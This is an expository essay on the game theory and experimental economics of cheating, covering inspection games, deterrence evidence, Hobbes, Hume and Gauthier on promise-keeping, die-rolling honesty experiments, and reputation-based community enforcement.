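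Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to limited rationality. They simulated the game with artificial agents who learned from experience. When the agents calculated perfectly, theft and inspection swung up and down but averaged close to the equilibrium. When about half the weight in each decision came from a random number, the simulated rates resembled those in the laboratory. Rauhut and Junker conclude that fines deter theft because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual explanation. The simulations show that noise is enough to produce the pattern, but they don't rule out other causes. The random numbers could represent either confusion or an unwillingness to steal, and some people stay honest even when nobody is watching. Slow learning probably contributed too. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, found that subjects adjusted only gradually to what the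 others did, and 30 rounds may be too few to reach an equilibrium that depends on such adjustment.

A later experiment with 200 subjects, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), varied the inspectors' rewards for catching thieves. In theory, larger rewards should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspection rose. In both experiments, the premise that each side's behaviour depends only on the other side's payoffs failed. People also responded to their own payoffs, as Becker assumed.

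Inspectors may also care about more than money. In *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026), 675 subjects played a game in groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the inspector, chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, and paid more for a higher chance. Inspectors earned nothing by catching anyone, so selfish ones would always have chosen 25%. But when a participant had chosen the penalty, inspectors responded to higher penalties by choosing higher chances of detection, the opposite of what Tsebelis's model predicts. When a computer drew the penalty at random, the chance they chose did not vary with it.

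The potential takers knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. They expected about the same chance whatever the penalty, even in the groups where inspectors checked more when penalties were high. Both Becker's condition and the mixed equilibrium assume that players know roughly how often the inspector checks. These subjects did not, and they could not learn it in a single round.

Heavy fines can also make punishment less likely after an inspector has found a suspect. In another experiment (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014, *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence*), subjects acting as judges saw imperfect evidence of guilt. They punished less often when the fine was high and the evidence uncertain, and worried much more about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go.

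### Certainty and severity outside the laboratory

Criminologists call the probability of punishment its *certainty* and the size of the punishment its *severity*. For a risk-neutral player in Becker's theory, doubling either has the same effect. The two effects are hard to measure in real life because sentences and crime influence each other. A state with a lot of crime may adopt harsher laws, which can make harsh laws look as if they cause crime. Long sentences also prevent crime by keeping offenders locked up, which is separate from deterrence.

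Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review written decades after the one that Tsebelis cited, picks out five studies that mostly avoid these problems:

- In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, persuaded many people to pay.
- In California, where a third serious offence could bring 25 years or more in prison, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people with one. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.
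- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect.
- In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult sentences.
- In a national survey, young men who reached adulthood raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

Nagin concludes that lengthening already long sentences deters few people, if any. The threat of jail for unpaid fines worked because jail was nearly certain for those who didn't pay, and even a short stay is unpleasant.

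These findings support Tsebelis less than they seem to. In his model, heavier penalties fail to reduce offending because the police respond by patrolling less. But police can hardly patrol less for someone who has just turned 18, and young people's offending in Florida still barely changed. The offenders themselves seem to have taken little notice of the heavier penalty. Teenagers may not have known about it, or may not have cared much about years in prison far in the future.

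Nagin finds much stronger evidence that certainty deters than that severity does, particularly for the certainty of arrest. One explanation is that an arrested person can lose his job and his family's respect, whatever the court decides later. Suppose the gain from cheating is 1, the loss from getting caught is 3, and the fine adds another 1. If an inspector catches one cheat in five, the average penalty is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the gain. Doubling the fine raises the average penalty only to 1, which equals the gain, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to 1.6. Becker's condition still holds in this example, provided that F includes everything that follows from detection. Offenders can therefore be more sensitive to certainty than to severity without enjoying risk, contrary to Becker's inference.

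In *Perceptual Deterrence* (2025), the psychologist Tyler reviewed a large body of research and found that the threat of punishment often influences behaviour, and that the most important factor is how likely people think they are to be punished. Nagin therefore recommends more police, or more visible ones, in places with a lot of crime.

In another method, *focused deterrence*, the authorities warn a small group of likely offenders what will happen if they continue to offend, usually while also offering them help. This resembles the committed inspector, who announces his plan before anybody has a chance to cheat. *Focused deterrence can reduce crime*, a systematic review of 50 controlled evaluations, found 23% less crime on average where the authorities had used the method. The figure doesn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the help, and only nine of the evaluations were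 randomised.

A fine can even remove a reason for keeping a rule. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. Becker's condition cannot explain this if the gain from lateness stays the same. The most likely explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teachers, and the small fine let them think of the extra time as something they had paid for.

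## Honesty when no one can catch the cheat

Becker's condition implies that a selfish player will cheat for any gain if nobody can catch him. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma promise each other to cooperate, and no outsider will ever find out what they do, each gains a point by breaking the promise. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether a selfish person has any reason to keep such a promise. More recently, economists have measured how many people are honest when they could cheat unseen.

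### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole make the case for cheating. The Foole argues that everyone must look after his own survival and contentment, so it cannot be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. His best example is a man who wins a throne by treachery and no longer has to fear what other people say or do.

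Hobbes limits his reply to cases where one party has already performed, or where some power can enforce performance. Without that security, he thinks, mutual promises are not covenants at all. The Foole is therefore like Column in the game where Row moves first. Row has cooperated, and Column can keep his promise for 2 points or break it for 3. Hobbes's argument for keeping it has six steps:

1. Where no common power keeps order, nobody can protect himself alone, so everyone needs allies.
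2. Allies band together because each expects the others to defend him.
3. Someone who breaks a covenant thereby declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him.
4. No society would knowingly accept such a person, so he can get in or stay in only through its members' error.
5. He cannot foresee their errors, so he cannot reasonably rely on them for his safety.
6. An act that a person should expect to destroy him is unreasonable, even if luck turns it to his benefit.

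The weak point is the third step, because only people who learn of a breach can draw conclusions from it. If Column defects in secret, his allies have no reason to expel him. Hobbes can use the fifth step to answer that Column can't be sure the secret will last. The strength of this answer depends on the risk of exposure and the size of the loss. If Column would lose 1,000 points by being exposed, a selfish Column should still cheat when the chance of exposure is below one in a thousand. The loss is enormous in Hobbes's state of war, where an outcast dies. In a large, peaceful society an exposed cheat can move to another town, so the same small risk deters him much less. If the risk is zero, the argument gives him no reason to keep his word.

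Hobbes treats the stolen kingdom in much the same way, answering that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed and that his success would teach others to rebel. These are good reasons to doubt that the Foole will ever get such an opportunity, but they don't explain why he should refuse it if he does.

### Hume's sensible knave

The Scottish philosopher David Hume illustrated the problem of the second mover with an example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither helps because he expects nothing in return, and both lose their harvests. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a cheat who is more careful than the Foole. This *sensible knave* agrees that society could not survive without rules of property, but he notices that a single dishonest act may add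 considerably to his fortune without doing society much harm. He concludes that the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

Hume admits that it would be "a little difficult" to satisfy anyone who thinks this reasoning needs an answer. He relies mainly on the feelings of honest people, who value their peace of mind and their integrity. A knave gives these up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". If a player values his self-respect more than the one point he would gain by cheating, he does better to keep his promise. A knave who feels no such loss still gets 3 for cheating and 2 for honesty.

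Hume also predicts that knaves will overreach. They mean to cheat moderately and secretly, but they give in to a tempting opportunity, get caught, and lose their reputation for good. This may be true of many cheats, but the risk comes from carelessness and discovery, so a knave who sticks to his policy avoids it.

The knave can fairly object that none of this gives him a reason to stop. Hume could accept the objection, since he says that a man who feels no reluctance to act basely has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we may expect him to act accordingly. Hume's position is then mostly a claim about how many people feel that reluctance.

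### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted an argument that would work even on people without moral feelings. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always makes the move that is best for him. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that a *constrained maximiser* does his part in the plan the players would have agreed on, provided he has assurance that the others will do theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a constrained maximiser cooperates with people he recognises as sharing his disposition and defects against everyone else.

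Gauthier accepts that keeping an agreement can be worse for the person who keeps it. Parfit (2001) sets out Gauthier's argument in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* before attacking it. Other people will exclude anyone who they know intends to break his agreements whenever doing so benefits him. Being excluded is worse for him than being honest, so it is better for him to be trustworthy. Gauthier claims that if having a disposition is in a person's interest, then acting on it is rational, even when the act itself is worse for him.

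The obvious alternative is to seem trustworthy without being so. Gauthier replies that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can often, though not always, detect their intentions. How translucent they must be can be worked out from the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let c be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability m and get 2 each, and otherwise both defect and get 1. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, he wrongly trusts him with probability e. He then gets 0 and the other gets 3, and otherwise both get 1. The average payoffs are

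constrained: 1 + cm − (1 − c)e

straightforward: 1 + 2ce

Constraint is advantageous when m ÷ e is greater than 1 + 1/c. The table shows four cases in a population where half the people are constrained, so m must be more than three times e.

| | m | e | Constrained | Straightforward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone is transparent** | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **People read each other well** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
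| **People read each other less well** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| **Nobody can tell the two kinds apart** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Hobbes's argument for honesty depends on other people finding out about a breach after it happens. Gauthier's depends on their recognizing a cheat before they deal with him, so it fails against a cheat whose intentions nobody can read, even if everybody learns afterwards what he did. It also depends on how many people are constrained, meaning willing to keep agreements with others who will do the same. In Gauthier's example, if only one person in ten is constrained, constraint is the better policy only when the chance that two constrained people recognize each other and cooperate (m) is more than eleven times the chance that a cheat exploits a constrained person he meets (e).

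Parfit's main objection to Gauthier applies even where people can tell how others are disposed to act. He imagines living on a desert island with a man who enslaves people by threatening to explode a bomb. The best protection is to become someone who visibly ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, the man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Ignoring the threat is now suicidal, although the disposition to do so was worth acquiring. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring it would still be rational. He later revised his view so that a person need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make his life worse.

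Parfit argues that Gauthier must go further and let people drop a disposition as soon as it stops being useful. But then they can also drop their trustworthiness, which helps them while they negotiate an agreement. Once the other party has done its part, they may be able to break their promise quickly and secretly. Gauthier could reply that a trustworthy person cannot switch off his character like that. Parfit answers that being unable to break a promise doesn't make it rational to keep it.

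The Stanford Encyclopedia entry raises a similar doubt about visible intentions, since it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention he would gain by ignoring. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (2010) points out that Gauthier does not specify how people come to constrain their future choices. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) finds that the argument works for one rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers, but that two rational people facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

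These are strong objections to the claim that cheating is always irrational. But they leave open whether people are inclined to keep their word, which matters more for predicting their behavior.

### Rolling a die in private

Undetectable cheating is hard to study because experimenters cannot detect it either. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) solved this problem by asking students in Zurich, at the end of other experiments, to roll a die in private and report the first number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs, and a 6 paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged the students to roll several more times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number showing at the end did not reveal the first roll. No one could tell whether a particular student had lied, but honest reports from a large group would be spread evenly over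 the six payoffs.

| Payoff reported (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **If everyone were honest** | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| **Reports by 389 students** | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, which paid nothing, so the 6.4% who reported one were presumably honest. Honest people roll a 6 only one time in six, which implies that about 6 × 6.4 = 39% of the students were honest. A selfish student would always report 5. About 35% reported 5, but about 17% would have rolled it anyway, so about 18% lied to reach it. A sixth of the selfish students rolled a real 5 and had no need to lie, so the selfish share was at most 18 × 6/5, or about 22%. Many of the remaining students lied but claimed less than the maximum, typically 4.

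The students averaged 3.52 francs. They would have averaged 2.50 if they had all been honest and 5 if they had all been completely selfish, so they took about 41% of what they could have gained by lying.

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi changed several features of the experiment and found the same pattern. Neither tripling the payoffs nor having the money come from another student instead of the experimenters made a clear difference. In another version, students took their coins from an envelope and dropped the rest into a box by the door, so the experimenters could not link even a report to a person. In that version, 33% claimed 5 francs, compared with 29% in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

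Some of this restraint apparently came from a dislike of looking greedy rather than from honesty. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi removed the die and let 34 students choose a payoff, five took less than 5 francs, even though taking more would not have required a lie. Students also became less honest with experience. Among 111 who took part twice, 32% claimed the maximum the first time and 52% the second.

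### Ninety studies

Other researchers have repeated the experiment with dice, coins and draws from urns. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies with 44,390 subjects in 47 countries. If payments are rescaled to run from nothing to $1, honest subjects would have earned 50 cents on average. The actual average was 62 cents, so subjects took less than a quarter of what they could have gained by lying.

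Larger stakes barely changed the average report, though the maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50. Where subjects reported repeatedly, up to 50 times, they reported somewhat lower numbers, unlike the returning students in Zurich. Differences between countries were also modest. One of the pooled studies, by Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz, covered 2,568 people in 23 countries. Payoffs and experimental design explained 37% of the variation in reports across the pool, and adding each subject's country raised that to only 46%.

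Discover's *The Many Kinds of Dishonesty* describes a later study of how people cheat, by David Pascual-Ezama and colleagues. About 40% of participants were fully honest, close to the Zurich estimate. Some of the others kept rolling the die until they got a good number and then reported it truthfully, instead of making one up. Others rolled but lied about the result, and a third group lied without rolling at all.

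### Being honest and seeming honest

The simplest explanation is that people lose something by lying, such as the integrity that Hume described. A person who would give up as much as 2 francs to avoid any lie reports a 4 honestly, because a false 5 would bring only one franc more. If he rolls a 1, he reports 5, because he gains 4 francs. But this does not explain why people falsely report 4, when a false 5 would be no worse a lie and would pay more. People must therefore mind bigger lies more, or also care how their report looks. A 4 did look innocent to the 41 newcomers whom Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked to guess the reports. On average, they expected 17% of people to report 4, about the share if everyone were honest.

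A wish to seem honest cannot be the whole explanation either. Abeler and colleagues show that people who cared only about money and appearances would often all make the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. Several other theories fit the pooled results, so the researchers ran new experiments with 1,610 subjects in situations where the theories' predictions differed.

In the first experiment, students privately drew a chip worth £4 or £10 and reported its value. The chance of drawing £10 was 10% for 146 students and 60% for another 328, so about 131 students in each group should have drawn £4. Only 80 students in the 10% group and 43 in the 60% group reported £4. If nobody who drew £10 reported £4, about 39% of those who drew £4 lied in the 10% group and 67% in the 60% group.

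If students avoided lying only because they disliked it, the two groups should have lied equally often, since the lie was the same in both. If they wanted to seem honest, they should have lied more often where good draws were common, because a false report aroused much less suspicion there. About 31% of the students who reported £10 in that group must have been lying, compared with about 78% where good draws were rare.

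In the second experiment, Abeler and colleagues changed what 340 students believed about others by asking some to imagine that few people had claimed £10 and the rest that many had. On average, the first group guessed that 41% of real earlier participants had claimed £10 and the second guessed 62%, but the two groups' own reports barely differed. In the third experiment, a computer made the draw, so the experimenters could see the result but still could not link it to a named person. Subjects exaggerated less than those who drew in private. The table shows each theory's predictions for how lying changes in the three experiments.

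| | Good draws become likelier | Others seem to claim more | Experimenter sees the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying has a cost** | No change | No change | No change |
| **Lying costs less when others lie** | Less lying | More lying | No change |
| **Lying has a cost, and people want to seem honest** | More lying | Either direction | Change |
| **Result** | More lying | No clear change | Less lying |

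The second theory predicts less lying when good draws are common because fewer people then need to lie, which makes each lie feel worse. Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered passed all the tests, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for appearing honest. The belief experiment was too small to detect effects below about 15 percentage points, so people may still imitate each other a little.

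Not everyone thinks both motives are necessary. In another paper called *Lies in Disguise* (2018), Martin Dufwenberg and Martin A. Dufwenberg assume only that people dislike being thought to have cheated, in proportion to the amount. Their model also produces honest people, selfish people and partial liars. By contrast, in *Why do people tell the truth?* (2012), López-Pérez and Spiegelman designed an experiment in which none of the motives then under discussion, apart from a dislike of lying itself, would lead anyone to tell the truth. More than a third of the subjects still did, which suggests that many people dislike lying whatever its consequences.

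### Guilt and promises

A lie about a die roll misreports a fact, whereas a promise to cooperate commits a player to an action. Economists have two main explanations for why a player might keep his promise. He may feel guilty about disappointing someone who he thinks expects him to cooperate, or he may care about keeping his word for its own sake, whatever he thinks the other person expects.

In a 2006 paper, Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg tested the effect of promises in a two-player game. The first player could take a modest sure payment for both, or trust the second player. The second could then take a large payment and leave the first with nothing, or accept less and roll a die that usually paid the first player well. Because the die sometimes paid the first player nothing, a first player who ended up with nothing couldn't tell whether he had been cheated or unlucky. When second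 players could send a message beforehand, they often promised to roll, and they rolled more often than those who couldn't send one. Second players who believed that the first player expected them to roll were also more likely to do so. Charness and Dufwenberg took this as evidence that people try to avoid the guilt of letting others down.

A promise both raises the other person's expectations and commits the promiser. Christoph Vanberg separated these two effects in a 2008 experiment. Pairs of subjects exchanged messages, and then the computer gave some of them new partners. Only the person making the decision learned of the switch, and he saw what the previous partner had promised the new one. The new partner still expected that promise to be kept. If guilt over disappointed expectations were the main motive, deciders would have honoured the other person's promise as readily as their own.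 Instead, they kept their own promises more often, and a promise made by somebody else had little effect. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their word itself.

Guilt can't account for the main effect of promises in Vanberg's experiment, though the experiment doesn't rule out that guilt sometimes matters. Whether people keep promises to avoid guilt or because they care about their word matters for agreements between strangers. A player who wants to avoid guilt may feel free to defect if he thinks the other expects him to. A player who cares about his word will keep a promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the other expects, if he dislikes breaking it more than he values the point he would gain.

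### Small stakes and partial anonymity

In these experiments, payoffs up to $50 made little difference to how much people lied, but that is weak evidence of how they would behave if a lie brought them a year's income. If people's aversion to lying stays the same as the prize grows, a large enough prize would tempt almost everyone.

Anonymity was also incomplete in most of the studies, because the experimenters usually knew who had reported what, even though they could not prove that anyone had lied. Since people care about seeming honest, some may have lied less as a result. The envelope experiment removed the link between person and report and found little change, but with only 137 students it could have missed a moderate effect. Unlike these participants, a thief who takes money that nobody will ever miss has no report to make plausible.

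In most of the studies the money came from the experimenters, but people behaved much the same in the nearly a dozen studies where it came from another subject. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which behaviour in these experiments correlated with cheating outside the laboratory.

Their pool leaves out experiments in which subjects could choose whether to take part after learning the rules. Outside the laboratory, people choose their jobs and business partners, and a position with many chances to cheat unseen may attract the fifth or so who lie as much as they can. If so, the average honesty of a group of students would overstate that of the people who hold such positions.

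## Reputation as a record of past conduct

A selfish player who can cheat unseen has no reason to keep a promise. He may have a reason if other players find out what he did and treat him accordingly, because cheating then damages his record. In the simplest case, two players meet repeatedly and see each other's every move.

### The same partner every time

Suppose both players follow the plan that Nash described to Flood and Dresher, in which each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects ever after. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round, worth R ÷ (1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + δP ÷ (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

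δ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

With the payoffs 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 1/2. If δ is 0.6, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 4.5. If δ is 0.4, cooperating is worth about 3.3 and defecting about 3.7. A larger temptation raises the threshold, which would be 2/3 if T were 4.

When players discount the future only because the game might stop, a δ of 1/2 means that the game lasts two rounds on average. Selfish players can therefore cooperate without a long relationship, but only if they don't know which round will be the last. If both know, they will defect in that round. Defecting in the round before it then carries no penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, however high δ is.

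In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared laboratory games that might stop after any round with games of fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, and its effect closely matched the theory's predictions.

### A new partner every time

Merchants often deal with people they will never meet again, who can't punish them later, but somebody else can. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a community of traders who change partners every round and know how the others have behaved. They follow a plan called *adjusted tit-for-tat*. A trader defects if his partner departed from the plan in the previous round and he himself did not. Otherwise he cooperates. In the round after a trader cheats, his new partner therefore defects against him, and the plan requires him to cooperate and accept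 a payoff of 0. Afterwards everyone treats him as before.

The plan works if no trader gains by departing from it once in any situation. The table shows a trader's payoffs in the current round and the next one. After that, he gets 2 a round in every case.

| Situation | Follow the plan | Depart from it | Following is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither trader cheated last time** | 2, then 2 | 3, then 0 | δ is at least 1/2 |
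| **The partner cheated last time** | 3, then 2 | 2, then 0 | always |
| **The trader himself cheated last time** | 0, then 2 | 1, then 0 | δ is at least 1/2 |

The threshold is again 1/2, but this is partly a coincidence of the payoffs chosen. In general, δ must be at least both (T − R) ÷ (R − S) and (P − S) ÷ (R − S). If S were −1 instead of 0, a cheat would lose more by accepting his punishment, and the threshold would rise to 2/3, while the threshold for fixed partners would stay at 1/2.

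The middle row shows why a trader who was never cheated still punishes a cheat. When the cheat cooperates, the trader earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he lets the cheat off, he also departs from the plan, and his next partner will punish him for it. Milgrom and colleagues point out that only the threat of being punished carries over to cases where punishing is costly, such as boycotting a profitable customer.

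No two traders need to meet often for this to work, but each must trade often with somebody, and his partners must know his record. Milgrom and colleagues prove that cooperation fails among traders who know nothing of each other. They imagine two endless lines of traders moving past each other in opposite directions. Nobody meets the same person twice, and nothing a trader does can affect, even indirectly, anyone he will deal with later. His prospects are the same whether he is honest or not, so in every Nash equilibrium everyone cheats at every opportunity. Milgrom and colleagues argue that this is why medieval merchants needed judges who kept records.

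### Contagion

In a town of limited size, unlike in two endless lines, a cheat may eventually suffer even if nobody can identify him, because the people he cheats go on to meet others. The economist Michihiro Kandori analysed this in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992). In his model, everyone starts by cooperating, and anyone who experiences a defection defects against every later partner. The number of defectors can at most double each round, so defection takes at least seven rounds to reach everybody in a town of a hundred people.

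This delay weakens the deterrent. If four players pair up at random each round, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who starts defecting has a two-in-three chance of meeting an uninfected player in the next round and getting another 3. He stays honest only if δ is at least about 0.69, compared with 1/2 for a fixed pair.

The threat may also not be credible, as the course notes *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explain. Someone who has just met the first cheat knows that most people are still cooperating. If he cooperates too, defection spreads more slowly and he meets more cooperators later. In the group of four, cooperating once more would lose him 1 point. In return, he would have a 2/3 chance of leaving one player still cooperating, and then a 1/3 chance of meeting that player in the next round and gaining 2 points by defecting on him. This is worth at most 0.44, so he prefers to punish. But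 suppose that defecting always brings only 0.1 more than cooperating, so that the payoffs are 2.1, 2, 1 and 0.9. Cooperating once more then loses him only 0.1, while slowing the spread is worth 0.22 at a δ of 0.9. He prefers to cooperate, and the threat fails. Kandori could guarantee that the threat is credible only if being cheated causes a large enough loss, and the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

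Contagion is also fragile, because a single mistake can end cooperation for everybody. Milgrom and colleagues note that Kandori himself calls such a code "brittle".

Glenn Ellison proposed a remedy in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, everyone sees the same random signal, which with some probability declares an amnesty and returns all players to cooperation. This makes punishment milder, so players are more willing to carry it out, because they gain less from slowing the spread of defection when an amnesty may soon end it. In the example with payoffs of 2.1, 2, 1 and 0.9, the threat of punishment deters a first defection if players give the next round of punishment a weight of at least 0.21, and they are willing to punish if the weight is at most 0.41. With a δ of 0.9 and a two-thirds chance of amnesty, the weight is 0.9 × 1/3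 = 0.3, which satisfies both conditions.

Players don't need the signal if they treat the rounds as several separate games. For example, rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on could make up one game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on another, with a defection in one game having no effect on the others. The next round of the same game is then ten rounds away, so its weight is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

With the random signal, cooperation survives small, independent mistakes. Players who always defect are harder to cope with, because someone who has met several of them may conclude after an amnesty that the town is full of defectors and see no point in cooperating again. Even without such players, Fudenberg and Wolitzky find in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* that the benefits of community enforcement shrink faster than those of a fixed partnership as mistakes become more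 common or the gain from defecting grows. They conclude that communities have the advantage in relationships where little is at stake.

### What a record must contain

Where people can look each other up, a cheat's next partner can punish him directly, and innocent people don't have to suffer. But it is hard to decide what the record should include. Suppose Bruno cheats Ana on Monday. Carla meets Bruno on Tuesday and defects, as adjusted tit-for-tat requires. Dario meets Carla on Wednesday. If he knows only that Carla defected, he can't distinguish her from Bruno and may punish her for following the rule. To judge her correctly, he must know what Bruno did on Monday and whether Bruno had a good reason, which may depend on what Ana did on Sunday.

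Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record *first-order* if it depends only on the player's own actions. A *second-order* record also depends on what each partner did to the player. eBay's ratings are first-order because users have no information about how a seller's past customers behaved. On Airbnb, users can also look up the feedback that a person's past partners received.

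In one model, members of a very large population meet at random and carry their records for life. If people live long and recording errors are rare, second-order records can support any outcome that leaves everyone better off than the worst the others could impose on them. People in good standing cooperate with each other and defect against anyone in bad standing, but those in bad standing can eventually earn their way back.

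First-order records do much worse. In the running example, a player gains 1 point by defecting whether his partner cooperates or defects. A first-order record depends only on his own move, so defecting also does the same damage to his reputation in both cases. Any penalty that makes him cooperate with a cooperator therefore makes him cooperate with a known cheat. The cheat then loses nothing from his bad record, so nobody has a reason to keep a good one. Clark and colleagues prove that permanent defection is the only equilibrium in which every player strictly prefers his move and no pair of partners settles on a result when another would suit both better.

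The conclusion depends on the payoffs. If S were −2, a player would lose 3 points by cooperating with a defector but only 1 by cooperating with a cooperator. A reputational penalty worth 2 points would then make people cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, and no one would have to record why they did so. Some earlier models also found cooperation with first-order records, but in equilibria that Clark and colleagues exclude as too delicate.

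Kandori's 1992 paper describes a shorter record. Each person carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which the community updates systematically. With such labels, the community can achieve any mutually beneficial result. Dario needs to know only whether Carla's label is good, because whoever changed the label has already judged her defection.

Labels work badly if people assign them privately and disagree. If Dario missed Bruno's offence, he thinks Carla cheated a player in good standing. Dario then defects against Carla, and someone who thinks well of her now thinks badly of him. Krellner and Han (2025), in *Words are not Wind*, propose to judge people only on their promises. Two players who trust each other publicly promise to cooperate, and observers think worse of a player only if he defects after such a promise. If either declines to promise, both defect and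 neither loses standing. Carla can then refuse to cooperate with Bruno even if others think well of him.

In simulations with a hundred players, this strategy became common and kept cooperation high, even though observers sometimes mistook one move for the other. But the model assumes that everybody knows for certain who has made a promise, which is plausible for a wedding but less so for a private agreement between merchants.

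### Leaving the punishment to others

Punishing a cheat in the prisoner's dilemma earns a point, but refusing to trade with one usually loses money. Suppose Bruno now offers Carla an honest deal. She gets 2 if she accepts and 1 if she sends him away. Sending him away helps deter cheating, but this mostly benefits other people, and she alone loses the 1 point. She would rather leave it to the next merchant, who reasons the same way. Game theorists call this *second-order free riding*, because the cheat is the first free rider and the person who lets him get away with it is the second.

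Legal scholars who study social norms often treat this as a basic weakness of informal enforcement. In *Norms, Repeated Games, and the Role of Law*, Mahoney and Sanchirico (2003) reply that it is a weakness of tit-for-tat, the strategy those scholars usually use as their example. They recommend "defect for deviate", in which players defect against anyone who departed from the strategy, whether by cheating or by failing to punish. If Carla deals with Bruno, she becomes a deviator too. With δ = 0.9, she loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 points if two later partners refuse to deal with her, which is more than the 1 point she gains from Bruno.

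Adjusted tit-for-tat also punishes people who fail to punish. Both strategies need more than a first-order record, because accepting a deal from Bruno is an offence only if Dario knows that Bruno was in bad standing.

Mahoney and Sanchirico have a different objection to such theories, which they call the counterfactual problem. In an equilibrium, everyone continues to expect the others to follow the strategy, even after somebody has broken it. When Bruno cheats, he shows that at least one person does not follow it. Carla must still believe that every later merchant will follow it and will punish her if she spares Bruno. If she doubts this, she may as well take the 2 points. Mahoney and Sanchirico infer that law helps people reach a cooperative equilibrium and also has to keep them there, which they consider more consistent with how law enforcement works.

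The objection is strong where a community has never seen a boycott, but weaker where people have seen one, because they have evidence of what others do after an offence.

### Records that players can edit

The records discussed so far have all been accurate, but real sellers sometimes pay dissatisfied customers to withdraw reviews. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies a large population of players who can each erase the latest entry in their own record. Partners see the remaining entries but not how long the player has been active, so they can't tell whether any are missing.

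A player who can erase entries from his record can defect, delete the evidence and meet his next partner with the same record as before. He therefore cooperates only if a good entry would improve his prospects by enough to make up for what he gives up now. In the running example, he gives up 1 point each time he cooperates. If δ is 0.9, the improvement must be worth at least 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1 points.

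His prospects are worth at least 10 points, because he can always defect and get 1 or more in each round, and at most 30, because he never gets more than 3. They can therefore improve by at most 20 points in total, which allows at most about 18 acts of cooperation on average. Someone who expects to be active for a thousand rounds thus cooperates in less than 2% of them. Pei proves more generally that cooperation almost disappears among players who live long enough, even if they are very patient.

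This reverses the usual lesson of repeated games, that a longer future makes people more honest. Pei finds equilibria with some cooperation when lives are of middling length. In one, "juniors", who have never cooperated, cooperate with "seniors", who have done so at least once and now defect against everybody. Juniors accept this because they hope to become seniors. If people live too long, the population fills up with seniors, and too few juniors are left to exploit. This equilibrium also requires that players give up less payoff by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. In the running example they give up 1 in both cases, and Pei shows that there is then no cooperation in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

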